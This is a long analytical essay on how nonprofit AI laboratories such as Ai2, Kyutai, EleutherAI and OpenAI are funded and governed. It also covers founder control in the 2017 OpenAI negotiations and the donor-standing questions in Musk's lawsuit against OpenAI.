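Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in Seattle in 2014, and his fortune still pays for most of it. According to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of its tax filings, the institute spent $43.6 million in 2021 and $145.4 million in 2024. Contributions made up 99% of its 2024 revenue.

The simple model of gifts and costs assumed that gifts grow 10% a year. According to these filings, contributions to Ai2 grew about 57% a year, from $53 million in 2021 to $204 million in 2024. That is very fast for a charity, but it doesn't change the model's result much. If a charity starts with four times the money it needs and its costs multiply by 2.5 each year, growth at Ai2's rate delays the shortfall from 1.7 years to about three.

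Ai2's tax status also seems to reflect its dependence on one fortune. In 2023 it switched from filing the tax return for public charities to filing the one for private foundations, which usually happens when a charity gets too much of its support from a single source.

Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund is replacing its general annual support with grants for specific proposals, and that they expect it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund's spokesperson replied that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

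The fund has a financial reason to be careful. At the usual 5% a year, $3.1 billion supports about $155 million of annual spending. Funding all of Ai2 at its 2024 spending level would take 94% of that, and the fund also supports bioscience and environmental work.

Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, announced his departure in March 2026. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier, and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Microsoft then hired Farhadi along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two leading researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Low pay probably doesn't explain Farhadi's exit, since Ai2 paid him about $2.1 million in 2024. The cost of compute and the donor's new priorities are both plausible explanations, and the first could have contributed to the second, because a donor has less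 reason to pay for large models if companies will always build larger ones.

The departures are good evidence that a charity struggles to keep people who want to train the largest models, but weaker evidence that Ai2 cannot carry out its mission of AI research for the common good. It still had about 200 staff and full funding for its 2026 programmes.

Its second source of support was a five-year, $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chip maker Nvidia to build open models for science. Particle.news' *Allen Institute for AI Launches $152M OMAI Project* splits this into $75 million from the NSF and $77 million in hardware and software from Nvidia. Spread evenly, the award is worth about $30 million a year, or a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024. GeekWire reported that a new computing cluster near Austin, Texas, came into use after the departures.

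By late 2026 Ai2 had mostly settled on work that needs less compute. In November Google gave it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into an open tool for climate projections (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). On 1 December it released a research agent with four billion parameters, which Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes as fully open. Ai2 normally publishes its models' code, training data and methods as well as their weights, so other scientists can repeat the work. Few frontier companies publish this much, and doing so does not require a frontier company's budget.

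Kyutai, a nonprofit laboratory in Paris, began in November 2023 with about €300 million, roughly what Ai2 spends in two years. Its main backers were the French businessmen Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Niel's cloud company supplied the compute. Kyutai concentrated on speech, and its best-known model, Moshi, can listen and talk at the same time. In December 2025 several of Kyutai's founding researchers launched a company, Gradium, with $70 million from investors including Niel, Saadé and Schmidt. Gradium sells voice technology, so its founders seem to have been motivated more by the chance to build products than by any shortage of compute.

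LawZero may face the capital problem later. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched this Montreal nonprofit in June 2025 with about $30 million, which he expected to cover some 18 months of research. That is about $20 million a year, the same as Musk's gifts to OpenAI at their peak. LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true without pursuing goals of its own. It could check whether an AI agent's planned action is dangerous. Donations can fund the early research, which can use small models. But Bengio said at the launch that the checking system would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Putting it to full use will therefore take a frontier budget, and he hoped to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at that scale.

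### Donated and public compute

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open alternative to GPT-3. They had no compute of their own. Google's programme for researchers supplied it for GPT-J in 2021, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied it for GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. With 20 billion parameters, GPT-NeoX-20B was among the largest models that anyone could download, but it was about a ninth of the size of GPT-3, which was two years older. Some of the group's leaders left in 2022 to start Conjecture, an AI safety company funded by investors.

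EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in 2023 and shifted towards studying models instead of building ever larger ones. Its Pythia collection preserves many snapshots from each training run, so researchers can see when a model learns a skill or memorises a passage. The leading companies rarely make such research possible for outsiders. Suppliers of free compute can stop at any time, however, so EleutherAI could hardly have planned a five-year programme around their donations.

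Mila, a research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, has more permanent funding from the Canadian and Quebec governments, its partner universities and companies. Its researchers use their own cluster and national computers. In 2014 Bengio and two colleagues at the Université de Montréal published a method called attention, which let a translation program give more weight to the relevant words of a sentence. Almost every large language model now uses a descendant of it. Discovering attention did not require a frontier budget, but the companies that could afford to scale it up made most of the profit.

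Governments can also pay for whole models. In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, publishing its weights, data and code. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier.

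France had done something similar in 2022, when about a thousand researchers trained BLOOM on its Jean Zay supercomputer. BLOOM matched the size of GPT-3, which had appeared two years earlier. Public projects have so far lagged the most advanced models by two years or more. Researchers can still use them to study how large models behave and to serve languages that companies neglect, but not to examine the newest risks.

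National computing programmes mostly divide their machines among many users. The US National AI Research Resource began a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers time on public and donated computers. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every three days.

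The financial case against public funding is much weaker than the case against donations. The estimated $10 billion of investors' money that Anthropic used to reach the frontier is a small sum in the US federal budget, and a government needs no return on it. The political case is harder to judge. When the NSF announced its award to Ai2, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented it as a way to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ai2 wanted to build open models, and the government happened to want to lead in them. If a later administration decided that open models were a security risk, Ai2 might have to choose between the grant and its policy of publishing everything.

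### A founder's own business

DeepSeek comes closest to a counterexample. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips, so the laboratory had hardware to start with. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on several reasoning tests as OpenAI's o1, first shown four months earlier. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

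DeepSeek's spending then rose sharply. Citing figures from the news site The Information, 黄 (2026) reported in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* that the company spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($180 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. Its revenue in those seven months was about 475 million yuan, too little to cover this spending.

DeepSeek first raised outside investment in June 2026, taking in about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). Liang contributed about 20 billion yuan of this himself, enough to pay for roughly 13 months of infrastructure at that year's rate of spending. The second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.6 billion) and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan, according to 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. DeepSeek is also preparing to list its shares in Shanghai.

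Rising costs therefore ended DeepSeek's independence from outside capital after about three years, much as the capital argument predicts. But Liang gave up very little control. Most first-round investors invested through a partnership that he manages. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years. The exception was a national AI fund, which invested about 980 million yuan outside the partnership. The 31 second-round investors have no votes either. They hold their shares through another partnership, in which a company Liang controls kept a 0.0001% stake.

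DeepSeek's investors, like Anthropic's, were eager and accepted few rights. 黄 reports that one family office in Hong Kong received offers of DeepSeek shares through eight channels. Some investors may have more influence than their votes alone give them, since the new ones include the Chinese state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom.

DeepSeek is weaker evidence about whether a charitable mission can last. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang told investors the company wanted only to make its models more intelligent. That aim is the founder's preference, and he can change it. DeepSeek has no charitable purpose for an attorney general to enforce, and Liang, unlike a donor, had a personal reason to spend billions because he held a stake in the company.

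### Earned income

Mozilla shows that a nonprofit can support itself on its earnings for a long time. The Mozilla Foundation began in 2003 with the Netscape browser's code and a pledge of $2 million from AOL, Netscape's owner. In 2005 it created a taxable subsidiary, Mozilla Corporation, to handle its commercial income, and it has kept all the shares. The company's main product is the Firefox browser, and its main income comes from search engines that pay to be the browser's default.

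Mozilla avoided the timing problem that a new laboratory faces because it inherited a product that Netscape's shareholders had already paid for. An AI charity that wanted to do the same would first need somebody to donate a good model. Open weights make this more plausible, but rivals can download the same weights.

Mozilla has no outside shareholders, but earned income has also left it dependent on a competitor, Google, which makes the rival browser Chrome. Mozilla's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that Firefox produced about 90% of the company's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google, or about three-quarters of Mozilla's income. He was giving evidence in an antitrust case against Google, to which Mozilla was not a party. The US government had asked the court to ban such payments, which could have ended most of Mozilla's income. In September 2025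 the judge let the payments continue but barred exclusive contracts.

### The laboratories nobody hears about

All these organisations lasted long enough to become known. A charity that never raises the money for its first model publishes nothing, and few people write about it when it closes. These cases show that a laboratory can do valuable work on $20 million or $150 million a year, but not how often others tried and failed. A fair test would need a list of every AI laboratory founded in a given period, including those with investors, and a record of what became of each.

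Investor-funded laboratories also fail, and their failures are easier to find because they involve large sums. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the Microsoft team that hired Farhadi, previously ran Inflection AI, which had raised about $1.5 billion. Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and Inflection stopped competing to build the most advanced models.

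## How founders gain and lose control

The amount of money a founder gives or raises does not determine who controls the organisation. DeepSeek's founder raised billions of dollars from investors in 2026 and kept nearly all the control. Musk supplied most of OpenAI's early cash donations but had left its board by the end of February 2018.

A founder can control a laboratory in four main ways. She can hold enough votes as a shareholder, have the right to appoint directors, run the laboratory as its chief executive, or supply something it cannot get elsewhere, such as money or a reputation that attracts recruits. The last of these gives her no legal right to control the laboratory. Her influence comes from the threat that she will withdraw her support, and she loses that influence once somebody else offers the same thing.

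Founders often have one form of control over a company without the others. Anthropic's founders control just over half of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the board. Altman ran OpenAI without owning shares in it directly, so the board could dismiss him in 2023, though he returned five days later after employees protested. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, found a similar pattern in surveys of 6,130 young American companies. A founder was still chief executive in 49% of them and founders owned most of the shares in 41%, but founders and other insiders held most of the board seats in only 21%. The correlation between running the company and controlling its board was 0.105, where 1 would mean that the two always went together. Owning most of the shares had no significant correlation with either.

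### The company OpenAI's founders tried to design

Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever began negotiating in August 2017 over a new for-profit company to raise the money OpenAI's donors could not. Musk had suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company beside the charity, in November 2015, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's software beat a leading player at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

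OpenAI's founders disagreed first about shares. Brockman was inclined towards an equal split. Altman testified that Musk wanted 90% early on, and that the figure later fell but "always was a majority" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Text messages between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, suggest that by 4 September Musk was unwilling to move from a range of 50% to 60%. Local News Matters reported from the trial that Brockman and Sutskever proposed a bare majority for Musk and 11% for each of themselves. That would have left about 27% for Altman, the staff and everyone else.

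Musk argued that he should have a majority because he would be providing almost all the money. Altman testified that the other founders' time and effort deserved more weight. Brockman testified that Musk also wanted a large stake to help pay for a colony on Mars. Musk and Altman also both wanted to be chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

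On 28 August, Zilis summarised Brockman and Sutskever's position for Musk in a note that appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They would accept Musk having near-full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, but they insisted on an "ironclad" agreement that power would be spread out after two or three years, whatever happened to the three men. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company, but the talks continued.

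### Four seats out of seven

On 13 September Musk sent Sutskever a plan for the board. The first investors, of whom he would be by far the largest, would appoint four directors. The ordinary shareholders would elect three, who would in practice be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because new investors and independent directors would join. He expected the board to reach 12 members, and probably 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

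Under the plan, nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed.

| Directors on the board | Share held by Musk's four appointees | Votes needed to add another director |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 15 |

Musk would have lost his majority when an eighth director joined, but his four appointees could have prevented this because any two of the seven directors could block an eighth. The board of 12 that he described to the jury would have existed only if at least three of his appointees had voted for each of the five additional directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could also have blocked new directors, but could not have forced one through. Even with 16 directors, Musk's four appointees could have stopped anyone from joining or leaving.

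Musk would probably have lost his majority of the shares sooner. If a founder owns a fraction m of a company, and the company sells new shares that make up a fraction s of the enlarged total, the founder is left with m(1 – s). If Musk had started with 55%, selling new shares that made up a tenth of the enlarged total would have left him with 49.5%. But Zilis understood the proposal to mean that "all the power rests with the board", so losing that majority would have mattered less than it sounds. The board would also have decided when to sell shares, and a company with a very rich main investor can postpone selling them for years.

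The two sides therefore mostly disagreed about when Musk's control should shrink. He accepted that it should, and the others accepted that he should have control at first, but the plan of 13 September set no deadline. A few years mattered a great deal because of how soon they thought AGI might arrive. In July Sutskever had told Musk that in as little as four years there could be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment. A limit of two or three years on Musk's control would have expired before then, but under an open-ended promise to reduce it, he might still have been in control.

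### From the break to Musk's departure

Two days after his email, Musk had a public benefit corporation registered under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. On 20 September, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control even if he did not now intend to. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because the company would matter more than any individual in it once it was close to AGI.

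In their email, Sutskever and Brockman questioned Altman as well as Musk. They asked why the title of chief executive was so important to Altman and noted that his stated reasons for wanting it had changed. They also admitted that they had avoided the question of control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

Nine minutes later, Musk told them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He refused to pay for OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool funding their start-up for free. Altman replied the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, one of several assurances that later mattered in the lawsuit.

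At the 2026 trial, Musk and Altman explained the break differently. Musk testified that initial control "would make sense" for someone providing nearly all the money, and that he would have lost it as investors joined (Bloomberg, *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*, 2026). He called the talks "brainstorming" and accused the others of breaking an agreement so that they could get more shares. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. He also said that when the others asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk replied that perhaps he should pass control to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Altman did not believe Musk would ever have stepped back.

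The emails support part of each account. In 2017, long before any lawsuit, Musk wrote that his control would change quickly. He also reacted angrily to a request for a binding time limit. This fits Altman's account of the contract, although that account rests on testimony from someone with a great deal at stake. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that money influenced them too.

The court did not have to decide between these accounts. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed the founders' worry about capital, Musk's email, the replies to it, his resignation and his insistence that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". That phrase may not have ruled out a for-profit, since in the fuller call notes quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk wanted to move from a nonprofit to something that was "essentially philanthropic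 endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". The jury later sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but Musk's claims were about the charity's assets and promises, not about how long he would have kept a majority.

Musk had no company to own, so his influence came from his seat on the nonprofit's board and his donations. Brockman's notes from that November record Musk complaining that he was providing 70% of the cash donations. Brockman testified that Musk stopped his quarterly gifts in 2018 to put pressure on the others, but the court's order dates those gifts to 2016 and 2017. Excluding rent, Musk gave about $25 million, or roughly five payments of $5 million, which fits the earlier date better.

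Piedmont Exedra reported from Brockman's testimony that, to resume donating, Musk wanted two more seats on the nonprofit's board and a promise from the others to stay for two years and not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. The others refused these terms but stayed at OpenAI.

Refusing was less reckless than it may seem, because donations might well have covered OpenAI's next year. Brockman wrote in his notes that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In September Zilis had reported that Brockman and Sutskever thought a serious campaign could raise hundreds of millions in donations. Altman was sure only of tens of millions, though he mentioned a donor who might give about $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. The founders worried more about the $10 billion they expected to need eventually, which Musk told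 them no donor would give.

Musk then proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", so that Tesla's income would pay for the research. OpenAI says this would have given it a $1 billion budget immediately. Because Musk ran Tesla, the arrangement would also have given him the control he had failed to get in September. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected to using Tesla for a smaller deal because the company had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns. In November they ranked their options in order of preference: a benefit corporation with an "appropriate control structure", a well-funded nonprofit, and leaving to start something else. They also considered removing Musk from the board but decided it would be wrong.

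In January 2018 the founders discussed selling a new cryptocurrency to raise $10 billion. OpenAI says that Musk agreed at first. By 31 January he had rejected the idea as a threat to everyone's credibility, and he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He was now threatening to withdraw his public support as well as his money, warning that unless things changed, his involvement would fall to near zero and he would "publicly reduce" his association with OpenAI.

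Musk resigned from the board on 20 February, promising to "continue to donate and advise", and paid just under $10 million in further rent. Altman testified that the departure raised doubts about OpenAI's funding, while Brockman testified that he mainly felt relief. Seventeen months later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, which meant OpenAI could replace Musk's money.

### When control should change hands

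Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, with one entrepreneur and one investor. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published the standard model in 1992. Yerramilli (2011) explains that it is about which of the two should have residual control when they may want different things. The investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about the work itself.

Suppose an entrepreneur with no savings needs $140 million from an investor. A year later, both can see whether the project is going well, and someone has to decide whether to continue or sell. To keep the sums simple, assume the investor receives all the money from the project.

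| Situation and decision | Money for the investor | Value of the work to the entrepreneur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going well, continue | $200m | $50m | $250m |
| Going well, sell | $210m | $0 | $210m |
| Going badly, continue | $20m | $50m | $70m |
| Going badly, sell | $100m | $0 | $100m |

It is best overall to continue a project that is going well and sell one that is going badly. An entrepreneur in control always prefers to continue. If the project goes badly, the investor can pay him to sell, but he will want at least $50 million, so the investor keeps at most $50 million. If the project is equally likely to go well or badly, the investor can expect no more than $125 million and so will not invest $140 million.

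An investor in control always sells, ending the project even when it is going well. She expects $155 million, so she funds the project. The entrepreneur would pay her the missing $10 million to continue, but he has no money.

The best arrangement here is to let the entrepreneur decide while the project goes well and the investor decide when it goes badly. The investor then expects $150 million, which is enough, and both decisions are right. Ordinary debt works roughly like this, because the owner stays in charge until the company fails to pay. A comment on the original paper, also titled *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, shows that this result requires an additional condition.

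In the model, control passes to someone else after bad results. But at OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever wanted Musk to lose control if the company succeeded, because success would make one person's control dangerous. A lender's right to take control after a default would not have helped them, since a company close to AGI would have no trouble paying its debts. Only a transfer of control on a fixed date, or at a technical milestone that someone else could verify, would have met their concern.

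The model also includes only the entrepreneur and the investor. A charity's mission is supposed to help people who take no part in their negotiations and cannot pay either side to change a decision. An arrangement can therefore be the best possible for the founder and investor but still be bad for the public.

### What control costs a founder

In *The founder's dilemma*, Wasserman (2008) described founders as choosing between being "rich" and being "king". A founder who gives up shares and power attracts better colleagues and investors, and ends up with a smaller part of a more valuable company.

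His 2017 study estimated how a company's valuation varied with founder control. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if insiders held most of the board. He then compared the points with the company's valuation just before its latest funding round, adjusting for its age, its staff and the type of investor. Across all the companies, he found that each point was associated with a 22.0% lower valuation. About half the companies had answered the survey more than once, and when he compared the same company over time, each point was associated with a 17.1% lower valuation.

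Those percentages are slightly too large because Wasserman's figures measure how much more a company is worth with one point less of founder control. The regression coefficients, –0.158 and –0.199 on a logarithmic scale, give falls in value of 14.6% (e^–0.158 is 0.854) and 18.0% for each extra point of founder control. A company whose founder kept both the top job and control of the board would be worth about 27% less than one whose founder had given up both.

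The gap was wider in companies at least three years old. Wasserman found no significant difference between industries that need a lot of capital and those that don't, though he had expected the gap mainly in the former. This finding is relevant to AI laboratories, although half of his companies had raised $7 million or less, which is tiny by the laboratories' standards.

A company's value may also affect whether its founders keep control, because investors push hardest for board seats in companies that already look valuable. Wasserman did not assume that founder control was always the cause of lower value. strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value* points out that replacing a founder can unsettle investors and that venture capitalists may push a company to take bigger risks.

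A founder who gives up control of a charity receives no valuable shares in return, so she has less reason to let go than a company founder does. Turning the laboratory into a company restores the choice between wealth and control, but a higher valuation is weak evidence of which is better for the mission.

### DeepMind, xAI and two newer laboratories

DeepMind's founders gave up their shareholder votes when Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis stayed on as its head. The founders later spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like that of a nonprofit. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting that independence. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

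Hassabis kept the chief executive's job and probably gained influence inside Google, but he could not make Google give up its legal control. DeepMind also depended on Google's money. Its accounts for 2019 show that Google's parent company waived about £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt. The founders could threaten to leave, but they would have had to start again without DeepMind's compute or research.

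Musk started xAI in 2023 with the kind of control he had wanted at OpenAI. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, so he now controls the laboratory through SpaceX. Regulatory filings before the merger put his stake at about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. Outside investors can therefore supply most of the capital but cannot outvote him. A founder who controls a company can also remove a public purpose from its legal form whenever he wants. xAI was originally a Nevada benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024.

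Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. According to press reports that year, she has one more vote on its board than all the other directors combined, so adding directors cannot dilute her majority. Musk's four seats in the 2017 plan, by contrast, would have become a smaller share of the board as it grew. Murati's control did not prevent several co-founders from leaving within a year.

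Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build a safe superintelligent system without selling other products first. According to CNBC, Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and Sutskever declined. He then became chief executive when his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. His refusal to sell suggests he has considerable influence, but the company has not published its voting terms, so it is unclear whether that influence comes from votes or from investors' unwillingness to continue without him.

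### Should one trusted founder be in charge?

The main arguments for giving a single founder control are that she can act quickly and turn investors down. A board of people with different interests may take months to agree to delay a profitable product or reject a takeover, and may still give in. Founders with secure control have refused offers that ordinary directors would have found hard to refuse.

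Speed depends on the founder's attention, though. Brockman testified that Musk was hard to reach, and in 2017 Brockman and Sutskever were already worried that Musk would want a great deal of control while giving very little of his time. A founder's control over investors does not remove commercial pressure either. Bloomberg reported that when OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had the safety risk he thought a for-profit structure creates, Musk said yes. A trust or charity that appoints the board can also resist investors.

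A founder in sole charge can also be badly wrong, with nobody able to overrule the decision. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. With a majority he could have acted on that view and moved the work to Tesla. His defenders can fairly reply that he was right about the need for billions a year and that OpenAI succeeded because it raised them, though it did so in a way he had not thought possible. Boards make serious mistakes too, and a founder usually knows the technology better than most directors.

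Succession is the easiest of the problems to address in a written agreement. A founder can sign one that transfers her votes to a trust when she dies, leaves or becomes unable to work. If Altman's testimony is accurate, Musk had given little thought to succession in 2017, and the other founders had good reason to worry about a structure that depended on his character.

The danger of concentrated power is harder to deal with. Musk himself wrote in April 2016 that OpenAI existed to keep the power of AI "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". How much one founder's control matters depends largely on how far ahead her laboratory gets. If several laboratories stay close together, the public still has alternatives when one of them makes a bad decision, and a founder's firm control may be worth the risk. But OpenAI's founders thought one laboratory could pull far ahead.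 Competitors could then no longer check its founder, and it might be too late to negotiate a limit on her power.

Brockman and Sutskever thought the nonprofit had worked because Altman acted as "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk. Their view supports having two strong founders who can block each other. This arrangement kept either man from controlling OpenAI for about two years, until they had a serious disagreement and Musk left.

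## What a donor can enforce

Musk left OpenAI's board without shares or a vote, so he sued in 2024 as a donor. Whether a donor can sue a charity depends largely on the terms of the gift and how soon the donor acts.

### General gifts, restricted gifts and charitable trusts

A general gift comes without terms, so the charity owns the money and may spend it on anything within the purposes in its charter. In California, those purposes bind everything a charitable corporation owns, including general gifts. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a charity wanted to lease out its hospital and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court held that the charity's charter committed it to running a hospital, however useful the clinics might be. The attorney general can enforce such limits, but the donor of a general gift usually cannot.

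A restricted gift is money given for a particular use. Under the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which nearly every state has enacted, the donor can release the charity from the restriction in writing. Otherwise the charity usually has to ask a court to lift it, and must notify the attorney general of the request.

California courts require three things for a charitable trust: a person, called the settlor, who intends to create a trust; some property; and a charitable purpose. A gift restricted to a particular purpose can be a charitable trust. Under the Third Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, money left to a hospital for its general purposes creates no trust, but money left to it to support medical research does.

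### Three gifts to a laboratory

Suppose a donor sends $5 million to a charitable AI laboratory with a note that says only "in support of your work". The laboratory later stops publishing its research. If its charter allows that, the laboratory has done nothing wrong. If the charter forbids it, the donor can complain to the attorney general but probably cannot sue.

A second donor gives $5 million for research whose code and results the laboratory will publish, and the laboratory's director signs a letter accepting the terms. In California the donor can probably sue if the laboratory spends her money on secret work. But if it spends the whole sum on published research in two years and only then becomes secretive, it has kept its promise. To control the later work, she would need a letter that also covers research she didn't fund, for example by requiring the laboratory to publish everything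 for as long as it exists. A laboratory has good reason to refuse such a term, since it would let one early donor restrict research that other people paid billions for.

The third donor uses a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity such as Fidelity Charitable. He takes his tax deduction when he pays into the account and later advises the sponsor where to send the money. The sponsor owns the money and has no legal duty to follow his advice. If it sends $5 million to the laboratory without mentioning any terms, the laboratory can argue that the sponsor is its donor and set no terms. He would be safer if the sponsor repeated his terms in its own letter.

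Musk's gifts raised all three problems. He gave to a charity that already intended to share its research, he says he attached terms, and he paid through intermediaries.

### The refusal to stop the conversion

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. He then asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for a preliminary injunction to block OpenAI's planned conversion until a trial. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win.

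The judge ruled on 4 March 2025 that Musk had not shown this. According to Fortune (2025), she offered a trial as soon as that autumn because of the public interest and the harm an unlawful conversion could do. A later Fortune article (2025) identified the main unresolved question as whether Musk's early gifts had created a charitable trust. The judge strongly indicated that she would be inclined to block the conversion if they had.

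By the time the trial began in April 2026, OpenAI had reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and completed the 2025 recapitalisation. The delay made Musk's task harder, because a court can stop a planned conversion with a simple order, but undoing a finished one would affect investors and employees who already hold shares.

### Who may sue

OpenAI asked the judge to decide the case in its favour without a trial, and she refused on 15 January 2026. At that stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk. Her order, which FindLaw reproduces, therefore decides some questions of law but not whether his account was true.

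The first legal question was standing, the right to bring the claim. The judge began with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), in which some of a college's trustees sued to stop it from abandoning osteopathy for conventional medicine. California's Supreme Court let them sue because the attorney general could not be expected to catch every abuse. It also remarked that donors who give for a particular charitable use have an interest in that use. Because no donor was suing in *Holt*, that remark did not bind later courts.

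In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship it had funded in heart and chest surgery. The donor, a foundation, said that the university had not appointed anyone who met the conditions of the gift.

OpenAI pointed out that the Second Restatement of Trusts (1959), on which *Holt* had relied, expressly denied settlors the right to sue. The Third Restatement reversed the rule in 2012, but OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change. The judge replied that California courts regularly use the Third Restatement and had allowed a donor to sue even before it appeared. She held that Musk had standing both as the settlor and through his special interest in how OpenAI used the gifts.

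OpenAI's best answer was that *L.B. Research* involved an unusual contract, under which the money would go to another medical school if UCLA broke the terms. Musk had no such clause. The judge thought the difference unimportant because the money in *L.B. Research* would never have returned to the donor either. Her reading is reasonable, but it is one trial judge's view of California law, and an appeals court could take a narrower one.

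OpenAI also argued that Musk had lost any legal interest in the money by sending it through YC.org and donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. His agreements with them stated that he no longer controlled it. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a federal appeals court rejected a donor's complaint that his fund's sponsor charged excessive fees.

The judge found Pinkert's case too different from Musk's. Pinkert sued the sponsor over its fees, and he had never kept a right to decide where that money went. Musk was suing the charity that eventually received his gifts, and he had used his right to advise the sponsors to send them there. Neither side could name a time when an intermediary had failed to pass on Musk's money as he directed. The judge added that a different rule would leave many charitable trusts without donors able to enforce them.

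### Did Musk attach terms to his gifts?

Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that he had made general gifts to a charity whose mission he liked. At trial, its lawyers argued that the donations came with "no strings attached", according to The Decoder (2026).

The judge held that the evidence was mixed and that this question needed a trial. She also held that a donor's purpose can match the charity's existing mission and still be specific enough to create a trust, as when someone gives a research hospital money for medical research.

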